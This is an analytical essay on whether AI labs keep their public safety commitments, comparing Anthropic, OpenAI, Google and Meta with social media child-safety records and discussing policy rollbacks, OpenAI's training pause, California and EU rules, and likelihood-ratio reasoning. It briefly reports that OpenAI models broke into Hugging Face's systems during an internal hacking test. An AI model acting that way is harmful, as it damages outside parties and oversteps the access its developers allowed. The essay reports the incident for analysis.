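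Anthropic kept one demanding part of its Responsible Scaling Policy but later rewrote others. The policy had committed it to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more capable, and to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic (2026) reports that in May 2025 it switched on its third level of safeguards, known as ASL-3, which is meant mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause and changed protection against theft by foreign governments from its own commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry.

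Anthropic argued that a lab that stops alone will fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, mostly accept this. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a firm won't follow. They also fear that other firms will use the change as an excuse.

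Many people had thought the promise was stronger than the footnote allowed. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. If that is right, the gap between what employees said and what the footnote allowed resembles the one between the headings and the small print in Meta's announcement of Teen Accounts.

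| Promise | Firm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework by February 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Met |
| The same | xAI | Draft on time, full version six months late |
| The same | Mistral, Z.ai | Still missing in July 2026 |
| Switch on ASL-3 safeguards when models require them | Anthropic | Met in May 2025 |
| Protect model weights from foreign governments | Anthropic | Weakened to a recommendation |
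| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Pause near a danger threshold, whatever rivals do | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Weakened or dropped, according to the Future of Life Institute |

### OpenAI's pause

A few weeks after the Future of Life Institute criticised these retreats, OpenAI did pause some of its work. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Separately, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that early tests suggested a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework.

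OpenAI stopped one kind of training for its newest products for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Smaller runs continued. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that by 1 September OpenAI was preparing to release Astra broadly but limit its most powerful hacking functions to a small group of testers.

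OpenAI's pause is better evidence than any framework, because a lab in a close race loses ground when it delays. It also shows that weakened wording doesn't always lead to weaker conduct. The institute's reviewers had objected that OpenAI's framework let it adjust its requirements according to what competitors did, yet OpenAI slowed down before its main rivals had agreed to do the same. But the pause was partial, it followed a serious incident, and outsiders rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of what it stopped.

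*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the proposals depend on the labs acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. Each lab could therefore sincerely support a slowdown but never slow down, because the others had not.

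### Which promises have become law

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the EU, developers can show they meet their AI Act duties by signing a code of practice with similar requirements. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral had signed the code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had declined.

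California's law and the EU code also require firms to report serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and the EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on severity. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, but the law now requires it to.

California lets each firm decide what its framework contains, which weakens the duty to follow it. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, much less detailed document to comply with the state's law. Anthropic kept its detailed promises in its voluntary policy, which it could change without breaking the law. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of that policy since 2023, five of them from 2026.

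California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's yearly revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion, a rate that earns $1 million in less than half an hour. The fine alone adds little deterrence, though a public finding that a lab had broken its own safety rules might cost the lab far more in lost customers.

### Three promises under the same codes

The codes used for Instagram's Teen Accounts also work for AI labs' promises, except that "default-on or opt-in" rarely applies. The table covers a promise that anyone can test, one that can be tested only with access to the firm's records, and one about what firms will do in a future emergency.

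| Code | Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months | Google will re-evaluate a model after a material gain in performance | Seoul signatories will not develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their own thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Specific | Vague | Vague, unless the thresholds are measurable |
| Date | Dated | Dated, as a rule already in force | Undated |
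| Visible from outside | Yes | No | No |
| Checked by an outsider | In part | No | No |
| Penalty | None in the policy | Depends on whether Google uses this framework to comply with California's law | None |
| Action or result | Action | Action | Action |

Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic publishes its reports on time, but it is harder to check whether the reports are right. An outside body reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Reviewers examine the substance of a risk report only in special cases, and Anthropic says its current models don't require that.

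Outsiders could see the jump in Deep Think's test scores that should have led to new evaluations, but they could not see whether Google had carried them out. Google could have settled most of the argument by publishing the date and results of each evaluation, though "material" would still have needed a numerical definition.

The Seoul promise is the most important of the three and the hardest to score. The firm itself sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. If it never halts a model, it may have kept its promise because no model was too dangerous, or it may have broken the promise without anyone noticing. A firm can also withdraw the promise shortly before having to act on it. For such promises, researchers should record every change of wording and treat an action that requires a sacrifice, such as OpenAI's pause, as stronger evidence than the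 promise's wording.

### Why the child-safety record might apply

Seven of the 11 signatories of the Safety by Design pledge on child sexual abuse also signed the AI safety commitments in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta and Google's YouTube have child-safety records going back more than a decade. How Meta's leaders handled private accounts for teenagers is relevant to judging their promises about AI. The argument from past conduct is weaker for Anthropic, which has never run a social network.

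The commercial pressure is also similar. Meta allegedly delayed private accounts because its growth team expected to lose teenage users. At Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached the thresholds at which costly safeguards would apply. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But pressure can more easily influence the conclusion of a danger test than a check of whether a teenager's account is private, because the test results often leave room for judgement.

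Finally, AI labs' safety promises take similar forms to child-safety promises. Many are vague, few name an outside checker, and the firms mostly grade themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Anthropic and Meta both said they had fully implemented most of the measures in their frameworks. The institute's expert panel gave Anthropic's framework a B- and Meta's a C-. The institute concluded that public commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its panel relied mostly on public documents and could not verify what firms said, so it may have misjudged firms that do more than they disclose.

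### Why the labs might be different

Labs publish more test results than social media firms. Critics could compare xAI's 50% limit with a score of 71.9% because both numbers were public. Meta has published no comparable pair of figures for Teen Accounts, such as a maximum share of teenagers who may see self-harm content in a week and the measured share. This is a reason to trust the labs more, but only on claims that come with a limit and a result.

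Some labs let outsiders test their models before release, which should also raise trust, though by less than it first appears. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their evaluators, and that other firms reveal little about whether evaluators may publish their findings. Almost no firm had a truly independent review of its own safety tests. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of one model finished only after staff had been using it widely for some time, so a danger inside the lab could arise before the testing was complete.

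The fears of AI labs' staff are harder to interpret. An engineer at Instagram is in no personal danger from grooming, but an AI catastrophe could kill the people who built the system along with everyone else. The September calls for a slowdown came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. Staff who are afraid have a reason beyond the firm's reputation to keep safety promises, and to speak out if managers break them.

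But fear can also be a reason to break a promise. A lab's leaders may sincerely decide that pausing is more dangerous than continuing because they believe a careless rival would be worse, which is roughly how Anthropic justified dropping its commitment. Staff also need a safe way to object, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by mid-2026. The institute's reviewers thought OpenAI's treatment of critics had not always matched its policy. On balance, the staff's fears are a reason to put more trust in a lab's motives, but not necessarily in its promise to act even if rivals don't.

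The biggest difference between child-safety failures and the worst AI failures is how often they occur and how easily people notice them. Someone with a test account can find out in an evening whether a stranger can message a child, and can repeat the test after the company fixes the problem. The worst AI failures may be very rare, or may never have happened before, so a clean record proves little about whether a lab is safe. Suppose five labs each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one in three years is $0.99^{15}$, or about 86%. Even if the yearly risk were 5%, there would be a 46% chance of three years without a catastrophe.

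This is a reason to trust labs' claims less, because outsiders have fewer chances to catch a false claim before it matters. It doesn't mean labs are less honest than social media firms. A lab might even try harder to prevent a disaster that could destroy it than a social media firm tries to prevent harms it can survive. Smaller failures can provide some of the missing evidence. The Hugging Face break-in exposed a weakness in OpenAI's safeguards without causing a catastrophe, and the new reporting rules should alert regulators to more such cases.

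### What a promise would do to the odds

The likelihood ratios from social media can show how much difference a promise might make. Suppose someone thinks a lab's safeguard has an even chance of working, then learns that the lab has promised it. The first two ratios below come from the 2009 European test of social networks, and the third is invented.

| Likelihood ratio | Where it comes from | Chance that the safeguard works | If the ratio is at either end of its 95% range |
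|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Private profiles for minors | 46% | 29% to 63% |
| 2.1 | Safety information for parents | 68% | 38% to 88% |
| 5 | Hypothetical | 83% | – |

A ratio of 2.1, for example, raises even odds to 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68%. A promise would have a ratio of 5 if 80% of the labs with a working safeguard made it and only 16% of the other labs did. An outside audit with a heavy penalty for false claims might produce a gap that large.

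None of these percentages is an estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic or any other lab. The two real ratios come from 24 social networks 17 years ago, and concern a privacy setting and a page of advice. Nobody knows whether a promise to block bioweapons requests is more like the first or the second. The ratio of 2 for the Seoul signatories can't be used instead, because it concerns whether a firm published a document, not whether a safeguard works.

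The even starting odds are arbitrary too. If only one in ten such safeguards worked, a ratio of 5 would raise the chance that a given safeguard works to just 36%. For a technically difficult safeguard, such as protecting model weights from a foreign government, the starting odds may matter more than anything the lab says.

A reader also cannot multiply together the ratios for several promises from the same lab. Three independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 2.1 each would raise a 50% chance to 90%. But a framework, a blog post and a chief executive's testimony may all be based on one internal judgement, and if that judgement is wrong, all three are wrong. A test by an outsider who can publish the result would add more evidence than a fourth statement from the lab.
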